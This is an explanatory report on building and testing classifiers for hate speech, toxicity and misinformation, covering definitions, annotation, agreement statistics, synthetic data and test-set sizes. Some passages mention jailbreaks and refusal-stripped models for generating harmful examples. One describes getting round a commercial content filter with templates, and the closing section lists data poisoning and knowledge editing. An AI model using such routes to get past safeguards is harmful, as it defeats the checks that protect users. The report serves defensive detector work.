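Reasonable definitions of hate speech can differ widely. Perspective's main score measures toxicity, a broader concept that Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines by its effect on a conversation. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service defines hate by the group under attack. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* also bases its definition on the target's identity, but its definition is wider than OpenAI's, and it notes that no universal definition exists.

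A real post, "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", from *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech* (Korre, 2025), illustrates the differences. Korre asked three experts in law or criminology whether posts like it could be prosecuted. Two thought that a call for deportation did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third considered when the post appeared and its allusion to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged it prosecutable. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each written definition by hand, so the services' actual scores could differ.

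| Definition | What it covers | Does it cover the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, toxicity | A "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of the discussion | That depends on the readers. Among supporters of the wall, probably nobody would leave. |
| OpenAI, hate | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" because of nationality, race, ethnicity, religion, caste, gender, sexual orientation or disability | That depends on who "they" are. Mexicans share a nationality, but people who crossed the border illegally need not. |
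| United Nations, hate speech | Communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are | Probably. Discriminatory language is enough, and the list of identities is open-ended. |

If the post falls outside OpenAI's hate category, it could still count as harassment, which covers harassing language towards any target. OpenAI's example is hateful content about chess players, which counts as harassment because they are not a protected group. An operator that removes hate but tolerates harassment would therefore have to decide whom the writer meant by "them".

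The published definition may also differ from the one that annotators used. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared Perspective's public definition with its annotation scheme in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service. The public definition describes a toxic comment as rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rater could therefore label the deportation post toxic for its rudeness alone, while a customer who read the public definition would expect the classifier not to flag it in a forum where it upset nobody.

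Examples can widen a definition too. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes synthetic training sentences built on templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence counts as hateful if the subject is a demographic group and safe if it is an object such as a black blanket. Few people who read only the phrase "promotes hate" would guess that it covers calling a group selfish. Adding 69,000 of these paired examples to an earlier model's training data raised its average precision on hateful content, measured across all levels of recall, from 0.417 to 0.551.

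OpenAI's definition of its category for illicit behaviour covers advice or instructions for illicit acts, but its example, "how to shoplift", is a request for instructions and contains none. Two careful annotators could label that phrase differently, depending on whether they followed the definition or the example.

Korre measured how much such differences affect a trained classifier. Crowd workers relabelled texts from existing collections under five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, and a catch-all that covered any of the four. A BERT classifier trained on one collection's hate-speech labels matched that collection's original test labels 82% of the time. It matched the new hate-speech labels for the same texts only 64% of the time, although the crowd workers had received the definition published with that collection. It matched the new toxicity labels 75% of the time, so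 the original labels may have captured something closer to general rudeness than to hate speech. Agreement among the crowd workers was low, so noise probably explains part of the drop.

The two broadest definitions, toxicity and the catch-all, gave the most consistent labels, so a definition can be broad and still easy to apply. But Korre warns that labels may be more consistent because they don't capture finer distinctions, which an operator needs in order to remove hate but leave swearing alone.

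### Asking for an opinion or asking for a ruling

Developers can ask annotators whether they personally find a post hateful or whether it breaks a written rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive.

They tested the difference on 200 tweets with 60 annotators, split at random into three groups of 20. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

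Annotators in the third group agreed no better than people who gave their own opinions, and they tended to disagree about the same tweets. This result matters most to anyone who plans to put a one-sentence definition at the top of an annotation task. The definitions in the table above are all about as short as the third group's, so an annotator who applied one of them to the deportation post would have to fill the gaps with personal judgement.

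High agreement among annotators shows that they are applying the same rule, but not that the rule is a good one. They could agree perfectly while applying a rule that classed every mention of religion as hateful.

Both kinds of labels are useful. Descriptive labels work like an opinion survey. They can show which groups find a text harmful, or train a classifier such as Bielik Guard to predict the share of raters who would object. But a survey needs many respondents. Röttger and colleagues mention one study that collected ratings from 641 people for only 15 texts. Most datasets have only a few annotators per text, too few to represent a population.

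Prescriptive labels suit an operator that has to enforce a policy. Facebook's guidelines for its moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages, and a classifier meant to apply those rules needs labels that follow them. Prescriptive labels also make disagreement between annotators useful for quality control, because it means that an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. With descriptive labels, disagreement may be a difference of opinion, and a majority vote discards that information.

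Problems arise when dataset creators do not decide whether their labels should represent the views of a known population or follow a written rule. They ask annotators a loosely worded question and treat the majority answer as correct, which produces labels that do neither. Röttger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most researchers had worked this way until then.

Later work has tried to make prescriptive annotation more thorough. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, relabelled offensive-language data under explicit criteria and found more agreement between people and language models than in the original datasets. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline each label is based on, which most projects fail to preserve. With that record, a company that drops a guideline can find the labels that depended on it instead of reviewing the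 whole collection.

### Falsehood and harm need separate labels

A vague aim such as "detect harmful misinformation" combines the question of whether a text is true with the question of whether it can hurt somebody. There are texts for all four combinations of answers, including true texts that can hurt somebody and false texts that can't.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| True | A working recipe for a chemical weapon | A correct bus timetable |
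| False | A claim that drinking bleach cures flu | A wrong date for a bridge's opening |

A fact-checking system would approve an accurate weapon recipe and reject a wrong date for a bridge. It would also reject a weapon recipe with an error that ruins the product, even though the error makes the recipe less dangerous. OpenAI's definition of illicit content accordingly does not mention truth, and none of the 13 categories in its moderation service covers falsehood.

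The United Nations also separates hate speech from false information, and its definition of hate speech does not depend on whether a statement is true. Its *Hate Speech, Mis- and Disinformation* further divides false information by intent. Disinformation is inaccurate and meant to deceive, while misinformation may be an honest mistake. A content-level classifier receives only the text, and a lie and an honest mistake can have identical wording, so its policy should avoid labels that depend on what the writer believed.

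Some texts need both a harm check and a truth check. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) introduces WSF-ARG+, a dataset of such texts taken from posts on the white supremacist forum Stormfront. It contains 227 hateful messages and 294 others, split into 1,615 claims. Annotators marked each claim as worth fact-checking, factual but unimportant, or not factual. A claim that 92% of abortion clinics are in black communities is worth checking. A plainly hateful anecdote about a trip to South Africa, which compares black children to monkeys, counts as factual but unimportant, so a fact-checker would skip it.

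According to the human labels, about half the claims in the hateful messages were worth fact-checking, compared with a third in the other messages. Annotators classed about 42% of the check-worthy claims in hateful messages as not hateful in themselves. In one hateful message, a true remark about Africa's natural resources leads into an insult about how Africans use them. A system that judged each claim separately could pass the remark as accurate and inoffensive and miss that it sets up the insult.

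The labels mark which claims are worth checking, not whether they are true, so the dataset cannot show how much of the hate rests on falsehoods. Ocampo and colleagues also report that hateful messages with check-worthy claims are more hateful than those without, based on average hate scores of 0.41 and 0.32 from OpenAI's moderation service. But OpenAI describes these scores as the model's confidence that a category applies, so the difference may only mean that such messages are easier for the service to recognise.

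Telling language models which claims were worth checking did not reliably help them detect hate either. Adding the human labels to the prompt raised the average macro-averaged F1 of three large models from 0.52 to 0.64, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.63 for four medium-sized models and from 0.60 to 0.55 for five small ones. The large models had scored low without the labels, and one got only 0.38, about what a program would get by giving nearly the same answer every time. Even with the labels, they did worse than the medium-sized models did without them. For now, the dataset is better evidence that the two checks measure different things than that combining them improves detection.

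### A boundary drawn wide, then redrawn

Anthropic, for example, deliberately chose a boundary for Claude Fable 5's biology classifier and later changed it. Biology is hard to divide into safe and dangerous topics. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that capable attackers exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

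The rule at launch was to block almost all biology, which was crude but left little doubt about what to flag. Anthropic expected many complaints from legitimate users and accepted them because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

Anthropic divides biology requests into four zones: clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both good and harm), very likely harmless but blocked as a safety margin, and clearly harmless. In August 2026 it moved the boundary to allow much of what had been blocked as a safety margin. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

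In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Opus 5 on biology requests about 85% less often than before. The company expected people to notice this most when asking about lab results, symptoms or biology coursework. Anthropic still blocked dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

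Whether the earlier blocks were errors depends on the definition. Anthropic calls them false positives because the requests were harmless. But the company had meant to block nearly all biology, so many of the blocks were correct by that standard. An error rate for this classifier is meaningful only alongside the version of the rules used to measure it.

The announcement does not report what share of harmful requests the classifier misses. The 85% figure does not show this either, because missing dangerous requests also reduces fallbacks. If one blocked request in a thousand had been harmful, missing all of them would have reduced fallbacks by only 0.1%. To measure missed harm, Anthropic would need to run each version of the classifier on the same set of harmful requests, labelled under the new constitution, and compare the share each version caught.

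### When the definition belongs to somebody else

Anthropic wrote its own rules and announced the change, but researchers who used Perspective did not write its rules and were not told when it changed. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found, 18 are critiques of the tool and 83 test it as a detector. The other 140 use it to measure something else: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate those models.

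Many of these researchers were studying hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a chatbot, and used the toxicity score as a substitute. It could be a poor substitute: on tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human labels for incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which its documentation did not mention. Anything harmful later in a long chatbot answer would have gone unscored.

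Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language change, but it also changed the scores that the same text received. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of prompts for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark. A developer who compared an old score with a new one could have reported progress that came entirely from the update.

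Researchers sometimes used Perspective to filter training data, label examples for training detectors and grade the results, all in the same work. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would then score well. If Perspective overrated the toxicity of African-American English, for example, filtering would remove that dialect from the training data, and the final evaluation would not reveal the loss.

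Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score new texts with it or rerun old experiments that used it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed baseline for later detectors, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

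They mainly want a successor to have a stated definition with known limits and a version number for every result, and they found no existing classifier that meets both demands. The open-source Detoxify models were trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflect its idea of toxicity. OpenAI warns users that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that rules built on the scores may need recalibration, but an operator still has to notice each change and retest its thresholds. Guard models that accept a new policy at run time let operators supply their own definition, which then needs a version number too.

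This criticism of Perspective is harsh partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own findings of bias. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that closed competitors may be no better and that outsiders have less evidence to judge them by.

### When reasonable people disagree

Critics of this approach can reply that some harms are hard to define. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Better instructions would not remove these differences, because they are not careless mistakes. Anyone writing a single definition has to side with some of these people against others, and writers who all have similar backgrounds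 may not notice they are doing so.

Detailed rules do not remove disagreement among experts either. Korre's three experts each spent about ten hours studying the hate-speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom and applying them to 100 hateful posts. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. All three considered only four posts prosecutable under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under British law. The task was difficult partly because the experts had to judge, without context, whether a short post could incite violence.

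Asking readers for their opinions instead of applying a rule still requires a definition, because someone has to decide what to ask, whom to ask and how many objections are enough to remove a text. If 30% of all readers but 80% of the targeted group find a post hateful, someone has to decide which figure should count.

A written policy can settle which view a classifier enforces. With one, annotators share a common standard, users can learn what a flag means, and critics can object to a particular sentence instead of an unexplained score. The policy can also include rules for borderline cases, such as sending them to a moderator. But writing a policy doesn't show that the chosen view is right, and no policy can cover every case. Röttger and colleagues add that annotators' biases can persist even under explicit guidance, so they recommend a diverse group of annotators for prescriptive work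 as well.

Korre's experts disagreed about the deportation post partly because nobody had told them whether to consider the political background, which the guidelines could have done in one sentence. The rule also has to suit the classifier, because a classifier that receives only the words of a post cannot apply a rule that depends on the post's date or the events around it, however consistently people have labelled the training data.

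## What labelled data does a detector need, and how much?

Before a developer can train a classifier to apply a written policy, someone has to turn the policy's rules into labelled examples. The developer needs three separate sets of these examples.

| Set | What the developer does with it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Adjusts the classifier's weights | Clear cases of every harm in the policy, and harmless texts that resemble them |
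| Threshold set | Chooses the score above which a text is flagged | Many harmless texts like those in the operator's traffic, and enough harmful ones to show what a stricter threshold would miss |
| Test set | Measures the finished classifier's errors | The same mix from other sources, with enough texts for every language and group that needs its own error rate |

The texts used to train a classifier, choose its threshold and measure its error rates have to be in separate sets. A classifier can memorise its training texts, and a threshold reflects chance features of the texts used to choose it, so error rates measured on either of those sets come out too low.

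*Baszta* shows that choosing thresholds on data without safe text can make a classifier flag safe text as harmful. Its developers had a set of 520 Polish prompts, of which 505 concerned crime and none was safe. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on part of this set. Because almost every prompt concerned crime, the best threshold for that category was only 0.025, and the classifier then flagged every safe text in a separate test. When the developers chose new thresholds on a mixed set of safe and harmful texts, the share of safe texts flagged fell to 5.5%, but F1 on the 520 prompts, averaged over the five harm categories, also fell, from 0.700 to 0.496.

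Tuning thresholds on labelled data can also change which of two classifiers scores higher. Baszta scored 0.699 with tuned thresholds on a held-out part of the prompts, compared with a published 0.619 for Bielik Guard at its default thresholds. When the developers tuned both classifiers on the same texts, Bielik Guard scored 0.782 and Baszta 0.712.

Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss. Baszta's developers compared their training data with a public Polish benchmark and found that it already contained 899 of the benchmark's 900 texts, so they dropped the benchmark as a test. Their search looked for identical texts and would have missed paraphrases. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on stored jailbreaks, they applied a stricter rule and used only conversations from red-teamers whose attempts had never been in the training data. Attackers tend to reuse the same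 tricks, so a random split would have put near-copies in both sets.

### Harmless texts that look harmful

Harmless training examples matter as much as harmful ones in setting the boundary between what a detector flags and what it allows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, whose constitution for chemical weapons lists both harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry and common medications.

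The team also trained classifiers without examples from the harmless list, though still with a fixed pool of ordinary harmless conversations. Adding the listed examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help because a classifier trained on mostly harmful examples of chemistry gives high scores to all chemistry. The operator then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking chemistry students, and more attacks get through.

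Test sets also need these lookalikes. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. An average over ordinary conversations would have hidden that difference.

Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones help only if they are labelled correctly. The team also generated attacks automatically, along with supposedly benign examples. Many of the benign examples were so close to the forbidden topics that they added noise to the training data, so the team did not use this material to train the chemical-weapons classifiers.

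### Gaps in coverage

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, found that existing safety datasets mostly cover open toxicity and contain too few examples of subtle bias, leaked private data, and risky medical, legal or financial advice. The datasets also seldom pair a harmful prompt with the response to it, and a classifier that reads both needs such pairs. The team merged older datasets into one with 106 categories but added no new human annotation. Merging can fill gaps in subject matter, but each label still reflects the definition its original annotators used.

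Labelled data covers harmful content less thoroughly outside English. Most of the Polish collections available to Baszta's developers had labels only for hate. About 1,246 of the 26,248 training texts concerned self-harm, of which 507 were synthetic and others were translated Reddit posts. Translated posts keep their topic but lack the slang a Polish speaker would have used.

Even a dataset designed for balance has few texts per group. HateBench has 7,838 texts covering 34 identity groups, or about 230 per group, of which about 123 are harmless. That is enough to notice a detector that flags 10% of the harmless texts about one group, but not to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

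Harmful text from current models is hard to collect because they often refuse to write it, as three OpenAI models did in the HateBench replication. Detector developers therefore need jailbreaks that still work, or a model without refusal training. AI companies have such models, but most outside researchers have to use open models that someone has altered to remove refusals.

### How far annotators agree

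Before training on a set of labels, a developer should check whether other annotators would have given the same ones. The raw rate of agreement is misleading when harm is rare, because two people who call almost everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The observed disagreement is the share of label pairs for the same text in which the two labels differ. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ if somebody shuffled all the labels among the texts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

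Suppose two annotators label ten texts. They agree that five are hateful and four are harmless, and they disagree about one, so the observed disagreement is 0.1. Their 20 labels consist of 11 "hateful" and 9 "harmless". Two labels picked at random from the 20 differ with a probability of

2 × 11 × 9 / (20 × 19) = 0.521.

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1 / 0.521, or about 0.81, while raw agreement is 90%.

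Now suppose they label 100 texts, agree that one is hateful and 98 are harmless, and again disagree about one. Raw agreement rises to 99%, but alpha falls to 0.66 because only three of the 200 labels are "hateful", and shuffled labels would agree about 97% of the time.

For HateBench, Shen and colleagues had two of three specialists label each output, and the third settled any dispute. Agreement between labellers, measured by alpha, was 0.846 overall. It was 0.961 for text from GPT-4 and 0.951 for GPT-3.5, but only 0.714 for Dolly2 and 0.610 for OPT. Labels can therefore be unreliable for part of a dataset even when overall agreement is good.

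### What disagreement does to the results

Disagreement between annotators limits a classifier's measured accuracy. If half the texts are hateful and each annotator independently mislabels a share e of the texts, two annotators will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e), compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. An alpha of 0.846 then corresponds to an e of about 4%, so even a perfect classifier would appear only 96% accurate against one annotator's labels. With an alpha of 0.61, it would appear 89% accurate.

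A majority vote of three such annotators would cut the label error rate to about 0.5% in the better case and 3.3% in the worse one. Real annotators gain less from voting because a sarcastic post tends to mislead all of them. Still, TweetHate, the best detector in HateBench, classified 86.6% of the texts correctly, so noisy labels probably explain only a small part of its errors.

Random labelling errors do less damage in training than systematic ones. If annotators mislabel a random 4% of clearly hateful posts, the classifier learns to give such posts a score of about 0.96, still far above most thresholds. But if they label every friendly use of a reclaimed slur as hateful, more labels of the same kind only reinforce the mistake.

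### Labels from models

A language model can label texts for a tiny fraction of what people cost. Becker and colleagues budgeted $15 to have GPT-5-mini label their new HateBench outputs. They first compared its labels with the human labels for the original 7,838 texts, and 86.4% matched.

Most of the mismatches were harmless texts that the judge called hateful (748). It called 270 hateful texts harmless, and it treated the other 48 mismatched texts as refusals or gave them no valid label. By the formula above, its alpha with the human labels is about 0.74. The 0.846 among the human annotators is not quite comparable, since it probably also counts their agreement on refusals, which are easy to recognise.

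A biased judge also distorts test scores. A detector that reproduced every human label would have an F1 of only 0.865 against the judge's labels, so a detector that shared the judge's bias could score higher.

Some of the judge's mistakes were on texts that people also disagreed about. Its labels differed from the human ones for 28.9% of OPT's texts but only 6.2% of GPT-3.5's. People agreed most about GPT-4's texts, yet the judge's labels still differed from theirs on 16.7%. The heavy swearing in GPT-4's harmless texts, which misled the hate-speech detectors, may have misled the judge too. The judge was also much less reliable on texts about Asian or Black people (F1 of about 0.75 and 0.76) than on texts about Christians (0.96).

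Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, found a similar bias in Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They kept only labels it gave a probability of at least 0.85, but 7% of these were wrong on one collection of human posts, 24% on another and 35% on a third, HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of the errors were harmless posts labelled hateful. Some of these errors are disputed cases, because the team counted a HateXplain post as harmless if its annotators had reached no majority.

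Human annotators can correct more of Llama's labelling mistakes by reviewing the examples where Llama and a BERT detector disagree most. Llama's labels were wrong in 40% of those examples, compared with 26% of a random sample. At those rates, a project with a budget for 1,000 human labels would correct about 400 errors by reviewing disagreements, compared with about 260 by choosing examples at random.

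### From a constitution to training data

Synthetic data reverses the usual order. Instead of finding a text and then labelling it, the developer chooses the label and has a model write a text to fit. Sharma and colleagues turned their constitution into training data in these steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training in refusing, writes questions on every topic in the harmful and harmless lists.
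2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another prompted model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Programs and models translate and paraphrase the examples, and wrap them in known jailbreaks, while keeping their meaning.
5. The team adds harmless conversations from contractors, so that the classifier also sees ordinary text.

When the rules change, the developer can edit the lists and generate new labelled data without hiring annotators. But the quality of the labels depends on the generator. If it writes a useless answer to a question about nerve agents and that answer is labelled harmful, the classifier may learn to flag the topic rather than harmful assistance.

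Developers without a helpful-only model run into other companies' safeguards when they try to generate harmful examples. Baszta's developers asked a commercial model for 200 short Polish prompts about self-harm, but the provider's content filter let through only 14. They then used templates to combine verbs, targets and contexts, which produced grammatical but less varied text.

Their synthetic prompts imitated the commanding style of jailbreaks, which was rare in their other data. Leaving out all the synthetic data lowered the average F1 on the 520 test prompts from 0.633 to 0.472, which is good evidence that style matters. Their result for crime is less convincing. F1 rose from 0.675 to 0.985 after they added 340 synthetic crime prompts, but 505 of the test prompts concern crime, so a program that flagged every prompt would also score 0.985.

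### Making false claims from true ones

A fact-checking system needs examples of false claims along with the evidence against them. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) creates these by introducing controlled errors into true claims. A language model first writes a short passage based on a news or encyclopedia article and links each sentence to the sentences in the article that support it. Other steps check and rewrite the passage until the article fully supports it.

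The model then makes one specified change from nine kinds, including swapping two names, reversing cause and effect, and adding an invented detail. One turns a prediction into a fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". Another shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", which is a different number. Because the pipeline keeps the original sentence, every example comes with the type of error, an explanation and the correction.

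Bai and colleagues generated nine false versions and one true one from each article. They produced 15,660 training examples this way and checked another 519 by hand for testing. Experts who reviewed 100 of the training examples agreed with 95% of the error labels, so perhaps one in twenty is wrong. A "false" label also means only that the article does not support the claim, so an invented detail could happen to be true.

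A classifier can score much higher when it is tested on the kind of data it trained on. On the 519 examples, models trained on InFi-Check data identified the type of error with an average accuracy of 91% to 92%, while the best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, reached 65%. On FRANK, an older collection of real errors made by summarising models, one of the trained models scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%. The two tests use different scoring, which may explain part of why the gap shrank, but the FRANK result is a better guide to performance on errors that weren't planted.

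### How many training examples are enough?

Shubeli and colleagues measured how much each batch of human labels adds to a detector's performance. They trained BERT detectors on one of three English hate-speech datasets and adapted them to another, covering all six pairings of original and new dataset. They adapted some detectors with human labels alone, and others with both human labels and the labels Llama was confident about. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve.

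| Human labels from the new dataset | Human labels only | Human and model labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Training on Llama's labels alone worked slightly better than training on 1,000 human labels. Once there were 2,000 human labels, adding Llama's made almost no difference. Combining the two took between 200 and 800 human labels, depending on the datasets, to beat the best result without human labels. The method for choosing which texts humans labelled mattered little on average, even though some methods found many more of Llama's errors.

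A poor labeller is less useful. OLMo-1B is a much weaker model, and its confident labels were wrong 41% of the time. With OLMo-1B as the labeller, the combination did slightly worse than 2,000 human labels alone.

Two thousand human labels help a lot only if they come from the same kind of text that the detector will classify. For one of the three datasets, the team had made its own test set from the published training data. On the official test set, the two adapted detectors scored only 0.657 and 0.683 after 2,000 human labels, while Llama itself scored 0.763.

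Better labels can replace a larger number of worse ones. The blog post *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises a Google project that replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels on examples where the model was least certain. The model's agreement with experts rose by 55% to 65%. Experts also set the standard for the test, so part of the gain may come from training on the same people's view of the rules.

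Larger models need few examples if they have already been trained for the task. *PSRT* (2025) trained existing guard models to reason faster, using between 2,500 and 40,000 examples, and found that 2,500 to 5,000 were generally enough. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of their training set for their linear probe because more examples did not improve it. Sharma and colleagues used complete language models as classifiers, and these kept improving substantially as the training set grew. This is probably because a linear probe has only one weight per activation and soon learns all it can represent, while a language model can keep learning to recognise rarer ways of disguising harmful content.

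The data a detector needs also depends on the kind of harm. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.997 for detecting personal data with about 35,000 training texts, but at most 0.674 for toxicity with 1.5 million. The share of positive examples in each dataset exaggerates this gap. In the personal-data dataset, 88% of texts contained personal data, so flagging everything would already score about 0.94, while only 8% of texts in the toxicity dataset were toxic. But personal data is also easier to detect, because items such as phone numbers have a recognisable form. What counts as toxic depends on the reader, and adding more training texts would not resolve that.

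### How many test examples are enough?

Testing can take far more labels than training, because the errors that matter are rare. If a classifier's false positive rate is F, the chance that it flags none of n harmless texts is (1 − F)ⁿ. If F is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no false flags in 3,000 harmless texts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, if a classifier flags none of n harmless texts, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n.

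A few false flags make the required number grow quickly.

| False flags seen | Harmless texts needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

These numbers apply only to harmless texts like those in the test.

Estimating recall precisely takes many harmful texts. If a classifier catches 90 out of 100, its true recall could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%. An operator who wants a separate figure for each of 14 harm categories needs that many harmful texts in each category. Baszta's test prompts included only four vulgar ones, which is the main reason the 95% interval for its average F1 ran from 0.493 to 0.797. Bielik Guard's lead in the fair comparison was well within the uncertainty.

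Collecting a representative sample of harmful texts from real traffic is slow. If 0.1% of texts are harmful, an annotator would have to read about 100,000 to find 100 harmful ones, which would take more than 800 hours at half a minute per text.

Even a careful annotator could spoil a sample in which harmful texts are rare. Suppose a sample contains 100 harmful texts and about 100,000 harmless ones, and the annotator finds all the harmful texts but mislabels 0.5% of the harmless ones. About 500 of the 600 texts labelled harmful would then be harmless. A classifier that flags 90 of the truly harmful texts and none of the harmless ones would appear to have a recall of 15%, although its true recall is 90%. At least one more person should therefore check every text that the first annotator marks as harmful.

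Developers often measure a detector's two error rates on separate datasets. Sharma and colleagues measured recall on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the training data, and refusals on 5,000 real conversations. An operator can then calculate precision for any base rate. However, the recall figure covers only attacks that the testers thought of. The refusal figure is also less precise than it looks, because an increase of 0.38 percentage points is only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations.

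Operators can also sample outputs more heavily from some score ranges than from others. In the earlier example of a million outputs, the classifier missed 100 harmful ones. Suppose 80 of these are among the 50,000 outputs that scored just below the threshold. If annotators label a random tenth of this group, or 5,000 outputs, they will find about eight harmful ones. Multiplying that count by ten gives a fair estimate of the total in the group.

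The remaining 20 are scattered among about 939,000 outputs with low scores. Labelling another 5,000 of those outputs would probably find none of them, and that result would still be consistent with more than 500 missed texts. Weighted sampling measures near misses well, but it can't rule out a kind of harm that the classifier does not recognise at all.

### How datasets age

Abusive language changes fastest in the communities that produce the most of it. *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (Yoder, Perry and colleagues, 2023) studied a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates. Almost a quarter of the forum's references to women were insults coined in that community, such as "femoids". A detector trained on older or more general posts would have no examples of these words. References to Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people were also becoming more common, so a dataset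 built around the forum's early targets would gradually cover less of its abuse.

Public test sets also become less reliable over time because their texts end up in the data that developers use to train language models. Shubeli and colleagues searched the OLMo models' public training data and found between a third and three fifths of the test texts from their hate-speech datasets. Researchers therefore cannot treat those texts as new to the models, although the overlap does not prove that the models had memorised the answers. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap for Llama, because its training data is secret.

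An operator needs fresh test texts at regular intervals, each with its collection date. Keeping an old set is also useful. If a new classifier scores lower only on the new texts, the language has probably changed, but if it also scores lower on the old ones, the classifier has got worse.

### The people who label

The 11,016 outputs in HateBench averaged 66 words each, or about 730,000 words in total. Each text received two labels, so the three people labelling them together read nearly 1.5 million words before settling any disputes. A third of the texts were hate speech. Shubeli and colleagues advise researchers who handle such material to set up safeguards for their well-being.

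Tired annotators also make more labelling errors. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates a person whose accuracy rises with practice and then falls with fatigue. The curve is assumed rather than measured, but a developer can check for the same effect by including texts with known labels in each session and comparing error rates at the beginning and end.

Models can do most of the reading, but the texts left for people may be more harmful than average. In the HateBench replication, a person had to read 124 new texts because the judge failed to give them a valid label. Of these, 56% were hateful, compared with 31% of all the new texts. A project that gives people the difficult cases should expect a similar concentration of harmful text and plan shorter reading sessions than the number of texts alone would suggest.

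## Can a detector ignore how the harmful text was produced?

Labelled examples teach a classifier what harmful text says, not how somebody got a model to write it. Usually the classifier does not need to know. Take the false claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19, an example of misinformation from Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. A chatbot could come to make this claim in at least five ways:

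- A user asks for an advertisement for garlic water, and the model writes one.
- A user gets past the model's refusals with a jailbreak.
- Somebody fine-tunes the model on texts that recommend the cure.
- Somebody plants such texts among the web pages that a developer collects as training data, an attack known as data poisoning.
- Somebody uses knowledge editing to change what the model states about this one subject.

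The claim is false and equally dangerous to a patient in all five cases, and the same evidence refutes it. A fact-checking system therefore needs no new parts when attackers switch routes. A detector that looks for jailbreaks would miss the other four routes, and its developer would have to build a new detector for each.

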